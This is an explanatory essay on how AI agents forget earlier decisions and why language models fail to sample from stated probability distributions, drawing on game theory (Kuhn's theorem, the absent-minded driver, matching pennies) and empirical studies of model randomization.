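*Conditional Recall* (2025) repeats an analysis by the game theorist Klaus Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three requirements, none of which follows from the others. A player must remember every earlier action, keep all the information gained, and be able to tell earlier points in the game from later ones. Common agent designs can violate any of these requirements.

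A model retains nothing between calls except what the surrounding program sends it again. If the program asks for each decision in a new prompt that omits the earlier decisions, the agent doesn't know what it did before. If the prompts are also identical, the agent can't tell whether it is making its first decision or its fifth.

Long conversations cause partial forgetting. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends handling them with compaction, in which the server replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. The summary may keep the agent's actions but drop the observations behind them, or the reverse. Chat interfaces can also discard the oldest messages first when the context is full.

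Reasoning often disappears sooner than that. Before a model processes a conversation, a small program called a chat template arranges the messages into one text, and some templates delete earlier reasoning. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template of Qwen-3, an open-weight model family, keeps only the reasoning that came after the user's latest message. Reasoning therefore remains while the agent is using tools but is deleted when the user writes again. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a multi-step conversation in which each step's inputs and outputs carry over to the next but its reasoning tokens do not. Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onward keep earlier reasoning by default, while older ones drop it, and developers can override the default. Two agents with identical instructions may thus differ in whether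 they still have access to a decision that appeared only in their reasoning.

Parallel copies of an agent, treated as one player, are forgetful in another way. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that one agent can have several instances in the same environment, where one copy does not know what another has just learned. It also describes agents whose parts act in different places before they can exchange information. An agent that developers first test in simulation is forgetful too if it later has to act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the tests.

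Sometimes the forgetting is intentional. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it learned about people it turned down. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) argues that the theory of forgetful players suits AI agents better than people, because people forget unpredictably, while designers decide what an agent discards.

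Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested how deleting an agent's earlier reasoning affects its ability to keep a secret. They had models host Hangman, thinking of a word while a simple program guessed its letters for four turns. They then copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the letters so far, and one was the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and rejected the others. Without their earlier reasoning, four open-weight models passed in 2 to 12 percent of 50 games each, and adding commercial-style memory systems that search past messages did not help. With all their earlier reasoning in the context, they passed in 82 to 98 percent. A fixed procedure in which the model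 rewrote a short private note every turn did about as well (76 to 100 percent) with roughly a tenth as many tokens.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot both leave the secret open and answer consistently with one fixed secret. This is compatible with Kuhn's theorem, even though the public conversation records all the host's moves, because the theorem covers a single play of the game, while their result concerns answers across copies of the same conversation. Suppose the board shows "ca_" and the possible words are "cat", "car" and "cab", equally likely. A host with no word in mind can answer a guess of "t" with yes one time in three. A yes makes the word "cat", and a no leaves "car" or "cab". One player in one game cannot distinguish this host from one that chose a word at the start. Copying the conversation can reveal the difference,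 because one copy can say yes to "cat" while another says yes to "car". With five equally likely candidates left, even a host that followed this method perfectly would pass the test only about 8 percent of the time.

The low scores therefore show that the models had stored no word, but they do not by themselves show that a single opponent could have detected this in a single game. Failing to store a hidden choice matters more when the choice is a real move. If an agent puts an item in one of two lockers and its program then deletes the reasoning where it chose, picking a locker again with the right probability does not solve the problem, because the item is already in one of them.

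### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example concerns a driver who has to leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit takes him to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

Both exits belong to one decision point, so there are two pure strategies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. A mixed strategy is a lottery between them, and it cannot earn more than 1. Now let the driver hold a separate lottery at each exit and continue with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so he earns an average of

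4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is largest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Even with a fair coin, he averages 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein, using a 1957 result by the mathematician John Isbell, show that separate lotteries can beat every pure strategy for someone with no opponent only if that person forgets in this way.

An agent program reproduces the driver's situation if it calls a model at each exit with the same prompt and no record of earlier calls. At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer both times and earns at most 1. With sampling at temperature 1 and a logit for "continue" that is ln 2 (about 0.69) above the logit for "exit", it continues with probability 2/3 at each exit and earns 4/3 on average, more than any agent that sticks to one plan can earn. If the program resets the random number generator to the same seed before every call, the two draws become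 identical, which turns the behavior strategy into a mixed strategy. The agent then continues twice with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes the first exit, which earns only 2/3 on average.

Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan on the road. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two times for every three times he reaches the first, so on arriving at an exit he should think it is the first with probability 3/5. Given that belief, the best probability of continuing, if he can set it for this exit and any later one, is 1/3, not 2/3. If he followed that reasoning at both exits, his expected payoff would be 1, the same as if he always continued.

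Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency once the analysis separates planning from action. In their view, as Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report it in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. That reasoning supports the planned probability of exiting, 1/3, and Pierpaolo Battigalli, Joseph Halpern and Itzhak Gilboa arrive at the same number. If the driver instead assumes that whatever he chooses now also governs later exits, the only rule he would not want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein remained unconvinced that one answer is right. For an agent, the choice depends partly on the developer, who can do the planning and state the probability in the prompt. A model that works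 out the probability afresh at each exit may settle on a worse one.

Gilboa treated the driver as two separate people, equally likely to reach an exit first. This version has another equilibrium, in which one of them always exits and the other always continues. They get home if the one who continues comes first, which happens half the time, so they earn 2 on average. The original driver cannot do this because nothing distinguishes his two selves. A developer can distinguish two calls by giving them different names, even if neither name reveals which call comes first.

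### Two moves that have to match

Forgetting makes separate draws better in the driver's case, but it can also make them much worse. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before the kick. The shot succeeds only if both picks agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. In a version with simple payoffs, an agent books one of two warehouses, Left or Right, in one call and sends a truck to one of them in another call that has no access to the booking. A thief guesses one warehouse and waits there. The agent wins 1 if the truck goes to the booked warehouse and the thief is at the other one, and 0 otherwise.

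If the agent draws one warehouse with a fair coin, stores the result and uses it in both calls, the two moves always match. The thief guesses wrong half the time, so the agent wins an average of 1/2. If each call instead draws separately, with the booking going Left with probability p and the truck going Left with probability r, the moves match on Left with probability pr and on Right with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). A thief who knows p and r waits wherever a match is more likely, so the agent wins only with the smaller of these two probabilities. Their product is p(1 − p) × r(1 − r), which is at most 1/16 because neither p(1 − p) nor r(1 − r) can exceed 1/4. The smaller probability is therefore at most 1/4. Two fair coins reach this maximum, which is half of what the shared draw wins, because the truck goes to the wrong warehouse half the time.

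This game has no Nash equilibrium in behavior strategies. Against a thief who guesses at random, an agent flipping two coins wins 1/4 of the time, and it would do better to choose Left in both calls, which wins 1/2. But a thief who expected that would always wait on the Left. *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that the shoot-out does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where the shooter kicks Left twice half the time and Right twice the other half. It sets these strategies aside on the ground that coordinating the two kicks would imply a form of memory. Software can easily store the one fact a forgetful agent needs to raise its chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2.

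A shared seed can replace the stored fact. If both calls give Left a probability of exactly 1/2 and use the same random number, they choose the same side, so reusing a random number helps here, although it hurt the driver. This is fragile because the two prompts differ, and the calls may give Left different probabilities. If one gives it 50 percent and the other 60 percent, they choose different sides whenever the random number falls between the two, which happens one time in ten. The seed also has to change between games, or the thief will learn which warehouse it leads to.

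### Drawing once or drawing at every call

Kuhn's theorem allows unlimited memory, which no agent has. Main and Randour studied how much of the theorem still holds when the player is a machine with a finite number of memory states. The machine starts in some state, chooses an action based on its state and the position in the game, and then updates its state. Each step can be random or fixed, and their results depend on which steps are random. An agent that keeps a notes file of limited length is such a machine, with the notes as its memory state.

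| Where the randomness is | An agent that works this way | What it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Start only | Draws a plan, stores it, and follows it exactly | Lotteries over a finite list of plans |
| Actions only | Keeps exact notes and samples each action | All of the above, and more |
| Start and actions | Draws a stored plan, then samples some actions as well | More again |
| Updates only | Samples what it writes in its notes and then obeys them | Some strategies that no other row above can, but not all of theirs |
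| Updates, plus start or actions | Samples its notes and also its plan or its actions | Everything that any finite-memory agent can |

In Main and Randour's setting, the players see all the actions and forget none of them, so the differences come from limited memory alone. An agent that stores a plan from a finite list cannot reproduce a fresh coin flip at every round of an endless game, because the flips can produce infinitely many sequences. Even over 30 rounds there are about 1.07 billion possible sequences of heads and tails. An agent that samples each flip needs no memory to do this.

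Sampling each action separately can require probabilities that keep changing, which an agent can avoid by storing one word. Suppose an agent should play A forever with probability 1/2, and otherwise flip a fair coin between A and B in every round. If it stores which type it is, it only has to play A or flip a fair coin each round. If it samples each action without storing its type, Kuhn's formula gives a probability of 3/4 for A in the first round. After one A, the probability of another is 5/6, then 9/10, then 17/18, and it keeps changing as long as the agent plays A. A finite-state machine that samples this way has only finitely many probabilities available, so it must eventually get them wrong. A language model with the whole history in its context doesn't face this limit directly, but it has to produce the probabilities through its logits and can easily miss the difference between 9/10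 and 17/18.

Main and Randour also measured how much memory it takes to replace a stored plan with fresh draws. Their construction tracks every plan that the moves so far still allow, together with the state each would now be in. For a machine with 10 memory states, 5 of them possible starting points, the construction can need 11⁵, or 161,051, states. They prove that some strategies require exponential growth of this kind. Hangman has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A host who has chosen a word only has to look up its letters, while one who hasn't must work out, at every guess, how likely the letter is across all the words that still fit.

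So when an agent's later moves have to agree with an earlier hidden one, as with the warehouse and the truck, it should draw once and store the result where later calls can read it. If the choice exists only in the reasoning, the template may delete it before the next turn. The stored result also has to stay private. Baldelli and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B tended to give its secret away when it played a patient with a hidden illness for medical students to diagnose.

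In a repeated hiding game, an agent should instead draw a new hiding place each round. The equilibrium is an independent 1-in-8 lottery in every round, so the agent needs no memory to play it. Separate calls that can't see previous hiding places also can't start alternating between them. An agent that drew one hiding place and kept it for the whole game would have the right odds only in the first round. Once the seeker had found the item, it could collect the same 7 or 1 in every later round. Over many such games that averages 1.75 per round, twice the equilibrium amount. "Drawing once" in Kuhn's sense means drawing the entire sequence of places, which works equally well as long as nobody else reads it. A seeker who did read it would find the item in every remaining round. If the agent sampled afresh each round, a seeker who broke into it would learn only the odds of each hiding place.

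Planning in advance also requires the agent to know its options at the start. Foo and Schipper observe that a player cannot include actions it is unaware of in a lottery over complete strategies, and may learn of them only during play. An agent browsing the web or negotiating by email is often in this position. It can still draw and store the few choices that have to match, and sample the rest as they come up.

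## Can a model follow a distribution it is given?

To test whether a model can follow a given distribution, researchers state the probabilities in the prompt, such as Left one time in eight, and ask for one choice. They repeat the request in enough separate conversations to compare the model's choice frequencies with the target. This stated-distribution task is the easiest case because there is no opponent and no equilibrium to work out. An agent that fails it will usually also miss an equilibrium mixture that it has computed correctly.

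### A step instead of a slope

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. If a model followed the instruction, its share of "1" answers would be close to p. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead answered "0" almost every time until p reached 50 percent, then switched to "1". At p = 45 percent, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, the highest setting Google allowed, did not remove this jump. Yang and Zhang found the same pattern in all eight models they tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

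When two answers have equal probability, a model's other preferences determine its choice. Asked to choose between two words at 50/50, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time, and across eleven word pairs it slightly favored the word listed first. These preferences disappeared when the probabilities differed at all. When the first word had a probability of 49 percent, the model never chose it in any of the eleven pairs.

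The results were messier with three possible answers. In one condition, models should have answered "0" 50 percent of the time, "1" 40 percent and "2" 10 percent. The actual share of "0" ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model.

Yang and Zhang also gave models a practical problem in which they had to work out the probability themselves. A fragment of genetic sequence matches two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments belonged to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. For the final counts to reflect the genes' activity, the model should assign the fragment to A 40 percent of the time. Five models worked out the 40 percent in every run, but all five then chose B nearly every time.

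An agent that always picks the more likely option plays a pure strategy. If told to hide Left one time in eight, it would always hide Right and lose 1 a round instead of 0.875. The extra loss grows as the mixture gets closer to even. If the seeker's prizes were 1.1 for Left and 1 for Right, the agent should hide Left 48 percent of the time and would lose 0.52 a round, but it would lose 1 by always hiding Right.

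### Coin flips and favourite numbers

According to *FLIPS* (2026), Hopkins and Renda were the first to study language models as random number generators, in 2023, and in 2024 Harrison found that ChatGPT-3.5 did better than people but that its numbers were less even than a computer's pseudo-random numbers. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Van Koevering and Kleinberg had models simulate single coin flips and sequences of 20. The models switched sides too often, avoided long runs and favoured one side on the first flip. People have the same biases, but the models' were often stronger. Raising the temperature weakened some of these biases without removing them. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), models reasoned accurately about a biased coin but still sampled it wrongly, and the size of the error changed with the wording of the prompt.

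Jang and colleagues found similar favourites in GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model they used for most of their experiments. They made 200 requests in each of several formats. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78 percent of requests. It picked 7 in 97 percent of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85 percent of coin flips. When they ruled out 42, the model complied and picked 37 in 52 percent of requests.

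### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o seven target distributions, again with 200 calls each, at temperature 1. One target was to answer 5 every time, which the model did. On each of the other six, at least 94 percent of calls produced the same answer. When the target was 70 percent A and 30 percent B, the model always answered A, and when they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. So it used the probabilities only to find the likelier answer. Another target was to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model never answered 2, 3, 4 or 5.

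At temperature 1, a 70/30 split between A and B needs a logit gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85. With no instruction about probabilities, the gap was 6.5. Adding the instruction to choose A 70 percent of the time widened it to 14.75, so the split would need a temperature of about 17.

Jang and colleagues compared remedies by measuring error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target shares and the observed ones. With two possible answers, this equals the difference between the target and observed shares of either answer, so answering A every time when its target is 70 percent gives an error of 0.30. They tried ten ways of prompting on five targets. Eight asked for one sample per call, and their average errors ran from 0.43 to 0.52. The eight included telling the model how far its earlier runs were from the target, naming its bias, and showing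 it 20 example answers in the right proportions. The other two asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of 20 answers or as a set of probabilities that ordinary code then sampled from. Both had an average error of 0.03.

Two of the failed prompts walked the model through the sampling step by step. One asked it to simulate a draw silently, which gave the lowest error of the eight, 0.43. The other told it to sample the way software does, using a random number between 0 and 1 that it made up. This method works if the number is random, but the model's numbers were not. On the 70/30 target they averaged 0.46 and never exceeded 0.65, so every one fell below 0.7 and the answer was always A. On two of the three five-way targets, the model's answer usually didn't match its number, agreeing only 20 and 37.5 percent of the time. Across all five targets, the lowest number it produced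 was 0.12. An agent that hides Left when its number is below 0.125 would almost never do so with numbers like these.

Describing the distribution was easy in that test because the prompt had already stated the probabilities and the model mainly had to repeat them. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, where GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. The error was 0.22 when Jang and colleagues asked in a single call how the population had answered, and 0.46 when they made 100 calls per question, each in the role of a different respondent. In a smaller sample, 57 percent of respondent-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 repeats. Describing was again more accurate than sampling, but an error of 0.22 is still far from exact.

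### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five other models. The sampling columns come from asking for one answer per call, and the last column from asking for lists of 20.

| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Error on a fair coin | Average sampling error, five targets | Average error of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78% of calls) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
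| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 is clearly less rigid than GPT-4o, though its supposedly fair coin flips still split about 70/30. Gemini 3 Flash's coin flips were almost fair, but it picked 42 nine times in ten when choosing a number, so success on one target distribution predicts little about success on another.

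*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 448 sampling problems, ranging from named statistical distributions to short programs with random output. It makes 100 separate calls per problem and counts a pass when a statistical test finds no strong evidence that the answers came from a different distribution. A real random number generator passes every problem. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super, passed 33 percent, GPT-4o 24 percent, GPT-5.4 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 5 percent. The two OpenAI models rank in the opposite order in the table, probably because most of these problems require a model to know the shape of a numerical distribution as well as vary its answers.

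Raising the temperature did help on this benchmark, with Nemotron's pass rate on the text and code problems rising from about 5 percent at temperature 0.1 to 40 percent at 1.2. A higher temperature can spread answers out when the model already gives several of them a reasonable chance, but it can do little about a logit gap of 14. Letting four models reason before answering raised their pass rates by at most 3.5 points.

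*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tests Gemini models on a game-like task in which the model guards four servers and must choose one to inspect. The prompt tells it to pick each with equal probability so that an attacker cannot exploit it. An attacker who knows the model's habits strikes the server it inspects least. If the model did pick with equal probability, the attacker would succeed 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 calls, the attacker would have succeeded 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

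The language of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models' coin flips were nearly fair in one language and extremely lopsided in another. In November 2026, Foster again found that Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the same option nearly every time when given probabilities to follow.

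### What post-training changes

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and earn rewards. Jang and colleagues suspected that post-training makes models worse at sampling, so they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three families of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With instruction tuning, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The base models also sampled poorly, and all three failed on both of the uneven five-way targets.

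The developers of OLMo-2 released a copy of the model after every stage of its training, which let Jang and colleagues follow the error as it grew:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | What the stage adds | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicting text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| Preference optimization | Favouring the better of two answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers a program can check | 0.442 |

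Longer training alone does not seem to cause the instruction-tuned model's higher error. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 but is trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5's error was 0.540.

These comparisons are weakened by a difference in prompts, since the base models received three worked examples and the tuned ones a plain request in chat format. Jang and colleagues removed this weakness in another experiment by using the same prompt throughout. They subtracted the base model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the tuned model's, then added varying amounts of the difference back to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125 percent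 of it. The probability of the model's top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 over the same range. OLMo-2's error rose from 0.236 to 0.410.

Since only the weights changed, this is good evidence that instruction tuning worsened sampling in these two families. It does not show which part of the tuning is responsible, because each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before. Mistral's model was publicly described as fine-tuned without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that technique cannot be the whole explanation. No one compared matched base and tuned models at the scale of the leading models, whose developers seldom release the base versions. Jang and colleagues suspect that rewarding one answer at a time favours repetition, but they did not test this.

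Other measurements partly agree. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit and measured the first-token probabilities. Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66 percent, while its base version gave no digit more than 14 percent. By contrast, Abaskohi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of three small models passed 1 to 9 percentage points more of their test problems than the base versions did. They point out that base models give more varied answers but sometimes produce impossible values. Post-training may therefore improve a model's knowledge of what a distribution looks like while making it more likely to repeat the same answer.

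### Many samples in one reply

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*. They gave models a table of observed frequencies and asked for new samples from the same distribution, for instance 84 samples when there were 12 possible outcomes. The samples from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini matched the target more closely than those from Python's random number generator.

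But a real random sample of 84 scatters around its target, so a list that regularly comes closer than that must have been built to match, with each outcome repeated about as often as its share requires. Pournemat and colleagues tested whether successive samples were independent, and all six models failed. One model wrote in its reasoning that it would repeat each outcome according to its count and that it had no way to shuffle the result. When Pournemat and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured the common outcomes, as in the other studies.

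Writing many samples in one reply is a different task from drawing one sample per call, because the model can see what it has already written and correct for it. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers at once, with a 49 percent probability of "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". With ten answers and a 15 percent probability of "1", independent draws would produce exactly one "1" in about 35 percent of replies and none in about 20 percent. Most models produced exactly one far more often, and Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8 percent of replies. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's lists of 20 were in nearly the same order each time, and that its lists for a fair coin alternated between heads and tails. When asked for a list of one, the model went back to favouring a single answer.

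*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, by requesting 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions, once in a single reply and once in 1,000 separate calls. In a single reply, the median model passed a statistical test on one of the 15 distributions, and the best passed on six. In separate calls, ten of the eleven models passed on none.

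An agent in the hiding game gains little from using a list in order, one item per round. Even if the frequencies were right, a seeker who had seen a few such lists could guess the next item.

### Letting ordinary code make the draw

If a model can describe a distribution but not draw from it, a developer can have the model reply with probabilities, such as Left 0.125 and Right 0.875. The surrounding program then draws a random number and takes the corresponding action. One of the two successful prompts of Jang and colleagues worked this way. Its error of 0.03 is about what chance alone produces, since 200 flips of a fair coin miss an even split by nearly 3 percentage points on average.

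The program can also pick one item at random from a list the model has written. Yang and Zhang doubt that this works, because the lists vary too little. The lack of variation does no harm for a single pick, because if exactly one item in eight is Left, the chance of picking Left is 1/8. Rounding is a bigger problem, because if every list of ten contains a single "1", the chance of picking "1" is 10 percent even when the target is 15 percent.

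Sampling with code doesn't correct wrong probabilities. An agent that reported a 20 percent chance of Left would lose 1.4 a round, more than if it had ignored the probabilities and always hidden Right. The developer also has to know in advance which choices should be random and what the options are. Yang and Zhang say that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct sampling code when asked to, but they show no data for this. They warn that in a complicated task a model may not notice that a choice should be random.

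Having the model write and run the code itself adds another risk, because the random number generator may be badly seeded. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models do this, the programs kept returning the same values, probably because each one ran in a fresh environment that started from the same seed. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the seeding code. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. When the models had to invent a seed, they tended to choose certain numbers.

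A simpler arrangement is to put a random number in the prompt and let the model convert it into a choice. Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more did this accurately for both a uniform choice among ten digits and a bell curve. The program must use a new number for every call and hide it from the opponent, who could otherwise make the same conversion and know the agent's choice. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that instead has the model write its own random string first.

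## Do language models play the mixture a game requires?

An agent in a game has to work out its probabilities from the payoffs and then choose according to them, and it can fail at either step. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) saw both failures in Mistral v0.3, a small open-weight model. The model correctly stated that the equilibrium of matching pennies is heads half the time, but it played heads in 77.9 percent of 1,000 runs. When Silva told it to follow the equilibrium, the share rose to 81.6 percent. Asked to choose by writing Python code, it wrote a program that flipped a fair coin. Silva then raised the opponent's payoff for a match on heads from 1 to 7, which lowers the model's equilibrium chance of heads to one in five, but the model still wrote a program that flipped a fair coin. An opponent who always played heads would earn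 an average of 3 a round against that program, compared with 0.6 in equilibrium.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

Asymmetric matching pennies, which can show whose payoffs a player responds to, comes from Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). Row wants to match, Column wants to mismatch, and one of Row's prizes is k times the usual size. Each cell gives Row's earnings and then Column's:

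| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let p be the chance that Row plays Top and q the chance that Column plays Left. Column earns 2 − p on average from Left and 1 + p from Right, which are equal only at p = 1/2. Row earns 1 + (k − 1)q on average from Top and 2 − q from Bottom, which are equal at q = 1/k.

Goeree and Holt had 50 students play each version once for real money, 25 in each role. With k = 2, 48 percent of Row players chose Top and 48 percent of Column players chose Left. With k = 8, 96 percent chose Top and 16 percent chose Left. In a third version, with k = 1.1, 8 percent chose Top and 80 percent chose Left. Column players came fairly close to their equilibrium shares of Left, which were 12.5 percent with k = 8 and 91 percent with k = 1.1. Row players should have chosen Top half the time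 in every version, but they chose it more often when their own prize was larger. Practice did not remove this tendency in a similar game, where, according to Goeree and Holt, the economist Jack Ochs found Row players still choosing Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

### What six models chose

Foster gave this game to three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). He set k to 2, 4 and 8 and the base prize to $10, $100 and $1,000, and had every model play both roles. The prompt described one simultaneous choice against "another participant" and listed everyone's earnings. It did not mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomize. No money was paid out.

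Each decision began a new conversation. Across the twelve combinations of letters and listing order, Foster collected 1,440 replies from each open-weight model for every value of k and role, and 360 from each commercial model. The margins of error are at most 2.6 and 5.2 percentage points. The open-weight models also played with reasoning switched off, answering with a single letter. The table gives the results with reasoning on, with Goeree and Holt's students for comparison:

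| Player | Top, k = 4 (%) | Top, k = 8 (%) | Left, k = 4 (%) | Left, k = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
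| Students | – | 96 | – | 16 |

At k = 8, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, about as often as people did. They differed more in the Column role. Haiku and Gemma came close to the equilibrium share of Left at k = 8, but they had played almost the same way at k = 4, where that share is twice as high. Qwen and Gemini nearly always chose Right. Foster's tests rejected the equilibrium probability in all 24 of these cells.

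At k = 2, every model's pooled share was close to the required one half in both roles, but the even split came from Foster's design, which listed each action first in half the prompts. As Row, Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so in at least 96 percent of theirs. Two copies of Gemma given the same prompt agreed every time, whereas two fair coins would agree half the time. A Column player who saw the same list could therefore earn 2 a round instead of 1.5.

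### From a correct calculation to a single action

The models mostly worked out the equilibrium. Foster read 68 randomly chosen replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. All 12 from Qwen and all 16 from Gemma gave the correct mixture, as did 17 of the 20 from Haiku in the Column role. Each reply then settled on a single action and gave a reason. One Gemma reply noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium and went on, "But since I have to pick one." Column replies that chose Right usually pointed out that Right has the larger equilibrium probability, the same reasoning that led Yang and Zhang's models to treat a 60 percent chance as certain. Replies that chose Left often broke the tie by picking the action with the higher joint earnings.

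Some of the reasoning followed level-k thinking, in which a player assumes a simple opponent and reasons one step further. A level-1 Row player expects Column to choose evenly, so at k = 8 Top looks worth 4.5 and Bottom 1.5. A level-2 Column player expects Row to reason like that and plays Right. Gemini tended to reason at level 1 as Row and at level 2 as Column, so what it expected as Row didn't match how it played as Column. If two copies met at k = 8, Row would earn about 1.01 a round instead of the equilibrium 1.875, because Column would almost always play Right against its Top. At k = 2, a level-1 Row player expects 1.5 from either action, which may be why the choice depended on listing order there.

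Picking one action is not necessarily a mistake. Against a Column player who mixes correctly, Row earns 1.875 on average from either action. Against Goeree and Holt's students, who chose Left 16 percent of the time, Top earned more than Bottom, averaging 2.12 to 1.84. Foster's prompt also said that the two players would never meet again, which gave a model little reason to expect an opponent who knew its habits. Picking one action is riskier when the opponent has already played other copies of the model. Gemini may also have recognised the experiment. Its reasoning summaries mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4 and 27 percent at k = 8, so some of its resemblance to human subjects could come from descriptions of them in its training data.

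Token sampling produced a real mixture in a few cases. With a $100 base prize, Gemma in the Column role chose Left in 7.5 to 27.5 percent of replies on each of the twelve versions at k = 4 and k = 8. Its choice depended on which justification its sampled reasoning reached. At k = 8, its overall share of Left was within about 2 percentage points of equilibrium, and always playing Top would have earned a Row player only 8 percent more than the equilibrium payoff. But the mixture barely changed when k fell to 4, so the match at k = 8 came from the particular prizes.

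### Favourite positions and labels

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, prompted 20 models to reason about the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose an action, 100 times each in separate conversations at temperature 1. Every model's answer gave the equilibrium as playing each action one third of the time. The total variation distance between that mixture and the models' actual choices ranged from 0.107 for GPT-4-turbo to 0.667, the largest possible value, for Qwen-2.5-Max, which made the same choice every time. A sample of 100 truly random choices would typically show a distance of about 0.06.

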